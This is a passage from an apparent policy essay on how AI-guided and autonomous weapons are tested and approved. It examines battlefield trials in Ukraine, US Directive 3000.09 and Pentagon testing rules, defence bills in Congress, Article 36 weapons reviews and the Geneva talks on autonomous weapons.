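An attack drone destroys its own camera when it hits, and the target usually lies behind enemy lines, where investigators cannot go. Even for the November 2025 strike, which was reported as a success, the tank is only "probable". Wrongful deaths are easier to establish when they happen on the victims' own side of the front. In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to Salon. Russian operators had selected the station, and the software picked only the exact aim point, so more accurate recognition software would probably not have saved the civilians.

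Observing only some attacks can also make the rate of wrong attacks look too low. Suppose 30 of 1,000 drone attacks hit civilians, and a second drone films 300 of the attacks, picked at random. Evaluators will see about nine wrong attacks. If they divide by all 1,000 attacks, they get 0.9 per cent, although the true rate is 3 per cent. Dividing by the 300 filmed attacks corrects this only if they were chosen at random. If units mostly film the attacks they expect to succeed, evaluators cannot correct the rate by changing the calculation.

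A weapon may also have a clean record because it encountered few civilians. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks one in 20 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. If it encounters 4,000 vehicles near the front line, where perhaps 20 of them are civilian, it will wrongly attack about one. It will wrongly attack about 100 if it encounters the same number in a town where half the vehicles are civilian.

Public figures on successful strikes usually omit the number of launches, so readers cannot calculate the success rate. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold during 2026. If launches also increased tenfold, the drones have become no more accurate, and wrong strikes may have increased tenfold too.

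First use in war also usually lacks a comparison group. If units save AI-guided drones for heavily jammed sectors, the drones' hit rate may look poor even if they are the better weapon, and their civilian harm may look low because few civilians remain in those sectors. A fair comparison is difficult in war but possible. Where either weapon would do, a unit could toss a coin to choose between AI guidance and manual control, then compare the results. The unit would give up little by doing this as long as nobody knows which is better.

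The people who report results have reasons to report good ones. Odessa Journal's *A new type of FPV drone has been tested in Ukraine* quotes Fedorov, by then defence minister, as saying that 80 per cent of resources go to weapons that battlefield data show to be effective. That is a sensible way to buy drones, but it gives a manufacturer no reason to report a strike on a farmer's car. Failures also tend to go unreported. *NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine* quotes Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, as saying that the few companies to try Ukraine either learned a lot or "decided to go home because they can't compete". Those that went home are unlikely to publicise it. Secrecy hides further results, and the Lithuanian guide warns companies that the information they collect may be a state secret.

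Even an honest and complete record may cover only about three months of attacks before a major update restarts the count.

### People who never agreed to take part

Research ethics starts with consent. The *Belmont Report* (1979), written by a US government commission and the basis of American rules on human research, says researchers should respect people's choices, weigh risks against benefits, and avoid burdening groups unlikely to benefit from the results. A family living near the front cannot refuse a weapons trial. If a drone hits their car by mistake, they do not benefit from the report sent to the manufacturer, but the company may gain a "combat-tested" label that helps it sell the drone abroad.

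Enemy soldiers haven't consented either, but they are lawful targets whatever weapon a force uses. The objection concerns civilians and, to a lesser extent, friendly troops, who are under orders. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger either group.

Since 1996 American regulators have allowed medical research without consent in emergencies such as cardiac arrest, when the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and there is no time to obtain consent. The patient must stand to benefit directly, researchers must consult the community beforehand, and an independent committee must monitor the data. An interceptor that protects a city from attack drones comes fairly close to meeting the benefit condition, because the people at risk from falling debris are also the people it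 protects. A drone that hunts vehicles on the roads of an occupied town is much further from meeting it.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out conditions for technologies that affect whole populations. Nobody can get signed consent from everyone near a new power station, so his conditions include approval by a democratically legitimate body, a duty to inform people, containment of the hazards, gradual scaling up, and a willingness to stop. He also asks whether there is another reasonable way to gain the same knowledge.

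Developers can increasingly test weapons for Ukraine on recorded combat data. Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform, holds more than five million labelled images from the battlefield, and Ukraine lets Britain and Denmark train and test their own AI models on its combat data, according to UA.News' *Ukraina integruje platformy sztucznej inteligencji służące do rozpoznawania celów powietrznych*. A developer can use such recordings to check, without endangering anyone, whether software can find an attack drone against a cloudy sky. The recordings are probably less useful for tests involving civilian life, because military drones mostly film places where their crews expect the enemy.

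Defenders of front-line testing argue that the alternatives kill people too. An artillery shell can't recognise anything, and an ordinary drone that loses its link may crash anywhere. A drone with AI guidance can continue to the target its operator chose, so delaying its use may lead to more deaths. A state under invasion may also reasonably accept risks that a state at peace should not. Andrew Hoskins, an Edinburgh professor who regards human control of such weapons as largely an illusion, told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

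This is a good argument for using imperfect weapons. The danger to Ukraine justifies sending an interceptor that works 60 per cent of the time, but it doesn't excuse failing to record what happens when the interceptor fails and learn from it. The argument is weaker for a foreign company's early prototype, because Ukraine's survival is unlikely to depend on it. Ukraine's government can accept risks on behalf of its own citizens, including those under occupation, whom it cannot ask, but not on behalf of civilians in Russia.

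Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that governments unsure what AI weapons can do may seek out conflicts to test them in. Ukraine didn't seek its war, but the foreign companies and states that now rely on the war for test data would lose that source if it ended.

### When first use counts as a trial

Limited use in combat deserves the name of trial if it has five things that ordinary deployment can do without:

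- **A written question**, with the answer that would count as failure. For example: does the drone switch to a different vehicle after losing its link in more than one attack in 100?
- **Operating limits** that the unit has agreed to keep, such as a marked strip of land, daylight, and tracked vehicles only.
- **Records** of every launch, including misses, attacks that the operator called off, and launches with an unknown outcome.
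- **A stopping rule** that takes effect without a debate, such as suspending the software version everywhere after one attack on a vehicle that nobody selected.
- **An outside reader** who sees the raw records, doesn't belong to the unit and has no interest in selling or buying the weapon.

If a trial has no question to answer and no stopping rule, a commander can always find something the weapon did well and carry on. The records may also never reach anyone who would object unless an outsider reads them.

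Ukraine's most clearly specified test of AI guidance took place in a staged scenario. In September 2026, seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits counted as a pass. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that six of the seven companies passed and were recommended for purchase. The ministry published the test's question, conditions and pass mark, and all three were clear. But a drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. The published scenario also includes no civilian vehicle, so the test measured hits but not wrongful attacks.

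"Test in Ukraine" meets part of the standard. Brave1 and the company agree the conditions beforehand, and the company gets a structured report. Brave1 is outside the unit that uses the weapon, but it isn't disinterested, because it exists to promote Ukrainian defence technology and finds production partners for the companies it tests. Neither the official launch page nor the Lithuanian guide mentions a stopping rule or a requirement to record harm to civilians. Individual trials may have both, and an official relying on a Brave1 report should ask to see them. Giving a weapon directly to a unit and receiving opinions in return is deployment with feedback rather than a trial, unless the company and the unit have added the missing parts of the standard themselves.

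Most of those parts would not slow units at the front. A unit can log launches automatically and agree on a stopping rule in one meeting. Arranging for an outside reader is harder, because Ukraine has good reason to fear that details of a weapon's failures will reach Russia. But Britain and Denmark already work with Ukrainian combat data inside a secure system that doesn't let them download anything, and outside evaluators could read the strike records in the same way.

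## United States rules on testing and approval

The main United States policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, counts any operational use as fielding. It requires realistic tests before fielding and monitoring afterwards, but no supervised stage in between. So an American unit that wanted to try an autonomous weapon in combat with an overseer, narrow limits and a stopping rule would usually need the same approval as a unit that wanted to use it without these safeguards.

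### Two approvals

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. Formal development follows a period of early design, so engineers can build and test an experimental weapon before any of these officials reviews it.

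| What the officials check | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish an engagement within set limits, or else break off or ask the operator | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions that include enemy action |
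| Faults found later | No separate check | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

It helps that the officials see the test plan early, before anyone knows the weapon's strengths and can design the tests around them. But the plan only has to meet a "sufficient standard" given the harm that a mistaken attack could do. The directive doesn't require it to set a pass mark or a number of test runs.

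The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon office closest to an independent tester, is not one of the approving officials, but the office has a seat on the working group that advises them. The office approves test plans only for major programmes and any others that the Pentagon places under its oversight, and a cheap drone may be in neither group. Such a drone must still be tested realistically, but the service that wants it does most of the planning and judging itself.

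Weapons that the Pentagon develops and fields have to pass both reviews. A drone it buys ready-made would presumably need only the fielding review, so the officials would first see the test plan after the tests were over.

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy, no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. It is unclear how many have done so since. Nearly every American weapon at the time was semi-autonomous or exempt, which could explain the early figure, but the services may also have avoided proposing weapons that would need three senior signatures. Either way, the review had not yet produced any results by which to judge it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly defence bill, reports that Congress has since required the Pentagon to send it annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons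 it approves and deploys. These reports give legislators information that is not available to the public.

### How much testing is enough

The 2012 directive required measures that would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Since 2023 the measures have only had to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. (The section on testing still gives the purpose of the tests as to "ensure" it, so the softening was not complete.)

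The newer wording is more accurate, because no number of runs can ensure that a weapon will work. But it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, or for which failure rate. A service could claim sufficient confidence after 30 clean runs or after 3,000. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains none itself. A reviewer should ask which threshold applied to the weapon and when it was set.

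The 2023 text adds that "adaptive adversaries" take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". A strict reading requires an enemy team that is free to adapt during the trial. Under that reading, a test report that doesn't describe such a team is incomplete.

### Changes after approval

A modified weapon needs new approval, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets, or expected countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved weapon that it falls outside the scope of the original approval. This is a good list, and an unusual one because under it, a new enemy tactic can be a reason to review a weapon that nobody has altered.

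The word "substantially" is a weak point in the rule. The service that owns the weapon makes the initial judgement about whether a change meets that standard, and the Pentagon's working group advises on whether a weapon needs review only when asked. A series of small updates could each go without review, even if their combined effect was large.

Smaller changes made after the weapon's first operational tests still need testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive also calls for extra tests of any new "operating state". For example, a drone might have four states: searching, tracking, waiting for confirmation and attacking. If an update lets it go from tracking straight to attacking, the table of permitted steps between states has changed, and the test office may order a retest of the whole weapon. Checking for changes in states and steps works well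 for software with distinct modes. However, retraining an image recogniser can change which vehicles a drone attacks without adding a state or a step, so testers would have to catch that through the general check on safety features.

Commanders in the field must also use each weapon in a way consistent with its testing and approval. This duty makes the weapon's operating limits binding. If a weapon has passed its trials only over open water, a commander who sends it over a town violates the directive, even if the software allows it.

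### The exemptions

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base, vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and target only equipment ("materiel" in the directive);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and target only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

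Weapons exempt from senior approval still need testing and legal review. The directive also calls for a written record of why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. This record is useful because a programme can avoid two senior reviews by describing its weapon as defensive.

The case for exempting supervised defences from senior review is that they have existed for decades, shoot mainly at missiles and drones, and protect people who may die while officials deliberate. This is all true of the Phalanx, but the Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify too. It defends against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision, and an aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside. Under the exemption, the operator's presence substitutes for senior review, yet the directive doesn't specify how many of the weapon's errors the operator must be able to catch. It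 would be better to base the exemption on the share of errors that operators catch in tests run at the pace of a real attack.

### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review, including its approvals and checks. The separate duty to test the weapon still applies, but no senior official has to confirm that the tests took place.

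The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and attaches no conditions to the weapon's use. Congress partly filled this gap in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and must identify the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Legislators may therefore learn that a weapon has skipped the review a month after its first use, and they may not learn whether anyone is supervising it.

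### The testing manual and what it leaves out

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets more detailed rules for operational tests. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and applies however the Pentagon buys the system. Besides the independent test data described earlier, it requires testers to evaluate the AI model inside the complete weapon, on the hardware it will run on and with the people who will use it. Tests of the model alone are optional. This is the right priority, because a recognition model that scores well by itself may still confuse its operator.

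Testers must also evaluate the consequences of errors, look for behaviour that emerges as the parts interact, and count how often the system does something it was not asked to do. Evaluation must continue while the system is in service. The operational test office can approve exceptions to any of these requirements for systems it oversees.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Developers use it to teach aircraft to manoeuvre. Generative AI includes the language models that could turn a commander's typed order into a plan for a group of drones. The manual might therefore cover a drone's image recogniser but not the software that flies it.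 Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous tests of both, but the manual gives testers no settled procedure for the flying software.

The exclusion is defensible because the test office judged the procedures for these methods immature, and a bad procedure could give false assurance. The manual provides for an update once the procedures mature. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised it since 2024, so a reviewer should check the Pentagon's directives website for a later version before relying on any part of the manual.

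Another law may eventually cover some of the gap. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defence act requires a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing the department's AI models, and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. If 200 soldiers tried a new weapon in a limited first use, its AI would fall below the threshold.

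### Fewer testers and a push for speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and did more than the law required. The Pentagon's budget request the following year proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

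Some duplication is likely because the services run their own operational tests. But the services also want the weapons, and the office exists mainly to provide a second review by people who don't. Directive 3000.09 also relies on the office for substantial work after approval, including setting standards for collecting data on fielded weapons and deciding whether a software change needs new tests. Each new autonomous weapon and each update adds to that work. The office now has fewer people to carry out the directive, though the cuts did not change its text.

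In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter says humans now initiate actions, but anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

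Both accounts can be true because the chapter is about the future. Doctrine does not approve any weapon either, but it matters to testers because a person who initiates each action does a different job from one who monitors a machine. A force that follows the new doctrine will therefore need new trials.

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that he doubted 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He quoted the memorandum's aims of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI. He asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops, what would protect civilians in countries that host those troops, and whether allies knew of autonomous weapons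 on or passing through their territory.

In the letter, Gallego argues that the United States could lose its right to operate bases in a host country if an autonomous weapon killed civilians there. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by feeding the weapon false information. Test teams that play the enemy usually try to survive or defeat the weapon, and by Gallego's reasoning they should also try to make it attack allies.

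Supporters of the memorandum can reply that the directive partly reflects a time when weapons were developed more slowly. Two rounds of senior approval suit a missile that takes eight years to develop better than a drone whose software changes every few weeks. This is a reasonable objection to the procedure, but not to the tests. Just Security argues for a modest revision of the definitions, and even that could have large effects, because the definitions determine which weapons need senior review.

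The 90 days ended on September 3. Three months later, the Pentagon appears not to have published a new directive, though it could have issued interim guidance or a restricted text. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so their members should know whether it has changed. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the standard for judging a programme.

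### Delay as a risk to report

Hegseth issued a memo in late September 2026 to speed up the purchase and use of counter-drone weapons, followed by a corrected copy dated November 5. He wrote that the department would not let "self-imposed restrictions" hold up its defences against drones. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such a weapon as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

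The memo addresses a real problem. Unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and an official who refuses a weapon is seldom blamed when a drone later gets through. Writing down the harm a refusal could cause makes that harm visible. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because they are jammers or supervised defences against equipment.

The record covers only the risks of refusing a weapon. Suppose an official handles 20 requests and refuses four because the tests were poor, and one of the 16 approved guns later fires at a friendly helicopter. The official's file would list the risks of the four refusals, while the helicopter incident would appear in a separate accident report, probably under someone else's name. An official who understands this will approve the next doubtful gun. The Pentagon could correct the imbalance by having officials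 record the untested conditions behind each approval as well as the reasons for each refusal.

The September memo also allows interim approvals. These could be the closest American equivalent to a supervised trial if each one came with an overseer, operating limits and an end date, but without such conditions they only allow a weapon to be fielded early.

The corrected copy now has units send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. It also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. The Pentagon did not explain the change to Vincent. It may only be tidying, because the deleted passages referred to a post attached to a different office. But the task force, which collects complaints about delay, now also handles the legal reviews before they reach the General Counsel.

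Plans for the new autonomous warfare command are moving just as quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets deadlines for discussing new purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December and nominating a commander by January 7. If Congress doesn't legislate, the memo's signatories expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers instead. The reported milestones don't include a revised directive or new test standards. The current directive applies to the whole department, so the command would have to follow it, but a smaller test office would provide oversight.

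### The defence bill for 2027

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would write much of the directive into law, so a defence secretary could not drop those parts unilaterally. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

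The draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. The operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. Human operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in or end an engagement, and the weapons would need a fail-safe return to manual control. The weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

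The draft also creates an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most valuable part because they include errors that overseers averted, which a register of accidents would omit. A shared repository would also let the team testing one drone learn of faults in another with the same recognition software. The repository will work only if units can report honestly without expecting to lose their weapons.

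In its text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology rather than hold these weapons back. The text's weak point is funding, because it would give the test office a larger legal duty in the same year that the Pentagon proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. With about 46 people to "ensure" the performance of dozens of weapons, the office will end up approving tests that others have run.

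The House passed its own version on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes the bill's programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, including those that arise in testing. Both chambers therefore want some kind of incident record, which makes one more likely to be in the final law. The House programme covers AI systems in general, so near misses by a weapon could be listed with faults in office software.

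The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong safeguards in the final act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. Field also reports that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers they have given it in recent years. If so, loosening the rules on testing may not reduce delays much, because the rules are not their main cause.

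The Senate's version stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed. In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still finishing a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The bill then became linked to a dispute over the war with Iran and to the December 11 deadline for funding the government. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran* reports that lawmakers were discussing whether to attach the bill to a temporary spending bill. On December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a combined package and said the text might come out that weekend, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026).

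As of December 5 there was apparently no final public text, so nobody outside the negotiations could know whether the bill still included the test criteria or the repository. If the bill fails this month, a new Congress has to start again in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they would probably bring back the provisions on autonomous weapons, which came largely from Democrats.

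### Supervised first use is allowed but not required

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon can go from its last test to unrestricted operational use on the day it is approved. Its operators must be able to deactivate its functions, and for weapons that use AI, the Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves, but nobody is required to watch for misbehavior. The Senate draft has the same limitation. It would require a weapon's design to allow supervision, but a drone can have a working stop command with nobody assigned to use it during its first month in service.

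Defenders of the current rules can point out that supervised trials already take place on ranges and in exercises before approval, and that the directive does not count these trials as fielding, so that services can run them freely. A compulsory supervised stage in combat would also be impossible for a weapon designed to work without a radio link, unless the force added a link that the final version lacks. A fixed rule might also produce nominal supervision, with one tired operator watching 12 screens.

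These are good reasons not to require the same supervised stage for every weapon, but they don't justify skipping the stage, because many faults appear only in places and among people that no test range reproduces. A weapon without a communications link can still start with limits on time, area and target.

The approving officials could already use the directive to support graded autonomy. They could approve a drone boat for daylight patrols in one stretch of open sea, and treat night patrols, coastal waters and new targets as substantial changes that need another review. But each substantial change requires two more rounds of approval by top Pentagon officials, so a service that expects to want coastal waters next year has a strong reason to ask for them now. A lighter review for widening an existing approval, based on records from the narrower use, would make it easier to start with a narrow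 one.

A compulsory supervised stage is most justified for weapons fielded under an urgent waiver, because officials know least about the faults of a weapon that skips the senior review. Congress already receives a notice giving the reason for each waiver and its expected length. It could require the notice to also state the operating limits, the overseer and the result that would end the weapon's use. A programme office could perhaps write these additions in an afternoon.

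## International law and proposals for common test standards

No treaty requires states to hold supervised trials of autonomous weapons. The closest requirement is the weapons review in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article doesn't mention trials, but lawyers can hardly complete a review of an autonomous weapon without test results.

### The review and who owes it

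Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. The duty covers imports, so a state that buys a foreign drone must review it even if the seller's government has already done so.

The Protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties, although American policy requires legal reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes a similar duty, which would bind every state. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reviewing Legal Weapons Reviews*, such a rule arguably exists, and states must make their best efforts to conduct a proper review but have wide discretion over how they do it. Outsiders cannot easily check those efforts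 because few states publish even their review procedures.

### Why lawyers need test results

The Lebanese Army's *مراجعة قانونية الأسلحة وفق المادة 36 من البروتوكول الإضافي لاتفاقيات جنيف 1949*, an article on Article 36 weapons reviews, points out that a lawyer can assess a sword by looking at it but must also understand a modern weapon's engineering, production and testing. The article reduces the practical questions to whether the attacker identifies the target correctly, how someone authorises the shot, and whether the attacker can limit the weapon's effects. The first two depend on the soldier when the weapon is a rifle, but largely on software when it is autonomous, and a lawyer can't assess software from a product description alone.

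If the drone that hunts tanks selected the wrong vehicle in one of 400 test runs in open desert and in six of 100 near villages, the lawyer could approve it for the desert only. If a stop order takes four seconds to work, the lawyer could also require commanders to assume that they cannot call off an attack in its last four seconds. These restrictions are the legal equivalent of operating limits, and their value depends on the quality of the tests.

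International law sets no error rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful. A weapon is unlawful in all circumstances if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires, but a drone that errs in 6 per cent of runs near villages might still be lawful over open sea. A weapon can therefore pass legal review while falling short of a sensible pass mark, so officials need more than that review to judge whether it is safe enough.

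A state has to complete its legal review before it uses a weapon in combat, even for a limited first use with a prototype. That review can draw only on simulations, ranges and exercises, so it will miss any problems that did not show up there. If the first weeks of combat produce results the lawyers did not expect, they need to review the weapon again.

### Software that changes after the review

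EJIL: Talk! argues that states must repeat a review whenever new information would affect the earlier conclusion, and lists Australia, Belgium, Germany, Norway and Britain as already doing this. It also recommends regular reviews for software that changes how it works after activation.

For an ordinary update, the lawyers need to know whether it affects which targets the weapon selects, when it attacks or how an operator stops it. Testers have to tell them, since even a change to the map display could delay a stop order. A weapon that learns in use is harder to review, because it may have changed since the last test without anyone issuing an update. The simplest solution is to freeze the software in the field and let developers learn from the weapon's recordings, so that each new version gets its own tests and, if necessary, its own review. If a force insists that the weapon learn in the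 field, the lawyers would have to approve the learning process itself, including limits on what it may change, and there is no well-established way to test that.

### What the Geneva talks proposed on testing

In 2016 states agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. It decides by consensus, so any country can block proposed wording. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the American delegation, explains that the group's task from 2024 to 2026 was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or a voluntary code.

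The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, contains the clearest language on testing. Under the draft, states should make sure that the people responsible understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The draft distinguishes these measures, which states "should" take, from their legal obligations. It does not set a pass mark or require independent testing or a supervised first use. It does call for weapons that people can deactivate in time, and for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements.

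The draft calls for a new review after an update only if the change has a "significant impact" on how the weapon selects and engages targets, or on its effects. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to "significant" as too permissive in *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the March session. A separate clause is meant to stop a weapon from significantly modifying its own "mission parameters", including through machine learning during use. That would prevent a drone from extending its search area, but it might not prevent the drone from gradually learning to classify more objects as tanks while its instructions still read "tanks only".

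Stop Killer Robots also warned that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, which always respond to the same input in the same way. This overstates the problem, because testers can run a learned system through a million simulated scenes and count its errors, and many image recognisers are deterministic once their developers stop updating them. But the campaigners are right that a state shouldn't be able to meet a testing requirement with simulations alone, because a simulator leaves out the conditions that nobody thought to include.

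By July 2026 the draft had improved on this point. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the draft's provisions on testing "in realistic and variable operational environments". The word "variable" is useful because 300 runs in one valley would not meet that standard. The July draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

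Much of this was lost in the last week of talks. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revision. According to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that a weapon "can be understood". The new wording is weaker in practice, because a commander who could understand a 400-page test report may never read it.

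The chair also removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons. States were to refrain, under the December draft, from manufacturing autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. This rule would have given a failed trial a legal consequence, at least when the failure showed that the weapon could not be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

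The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Without a standard of reliability, a state could test a weapon thoroughly, find it unreliable and field it anyway. Removing the references to design and development also weakens the link to the stage when most testing takes place.

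Neither the drafts nor the final report is legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said before the adoption that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Existing law, including Article 36, still binds the same states as before.

### The November conference and the vote in New York

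In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December, but they don't oblige states to negotiate.

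The parties to the Geneva convention began their five-yearly review conference on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States preferred to spend five years drafting voluntary guidelines.

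The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding agreement was still possible. The deleted language on testing could return, but it probably would not be in force before 2028.

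Supporters of a treaty could also seek a conference to negotiate a new protocol, which the convention requires if a majority of its parties ask for one. Human Rights Watch counts 70 of the 128 parties as supporters of negotiations. But if the conference also worked by consensus, it would face the same vetoes. States could instead negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That would probably produce a treaty with stronger rules but without the main military powers. Just Security warns that this could also make it harder for allies to fight together. A force that had promised to use only tested weapons would have to decide what to do about an ally's untested ones.

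### Voluntary and national commitments

Four other sets of commitments cover some of the same ground.

In 2023 the United States launched the **Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy**, which is not legally binding. More than 50 states supported it by late 2024. They agree that military AI should be rigorously tested for well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning or updating, they should check, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features have not deteriorated. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

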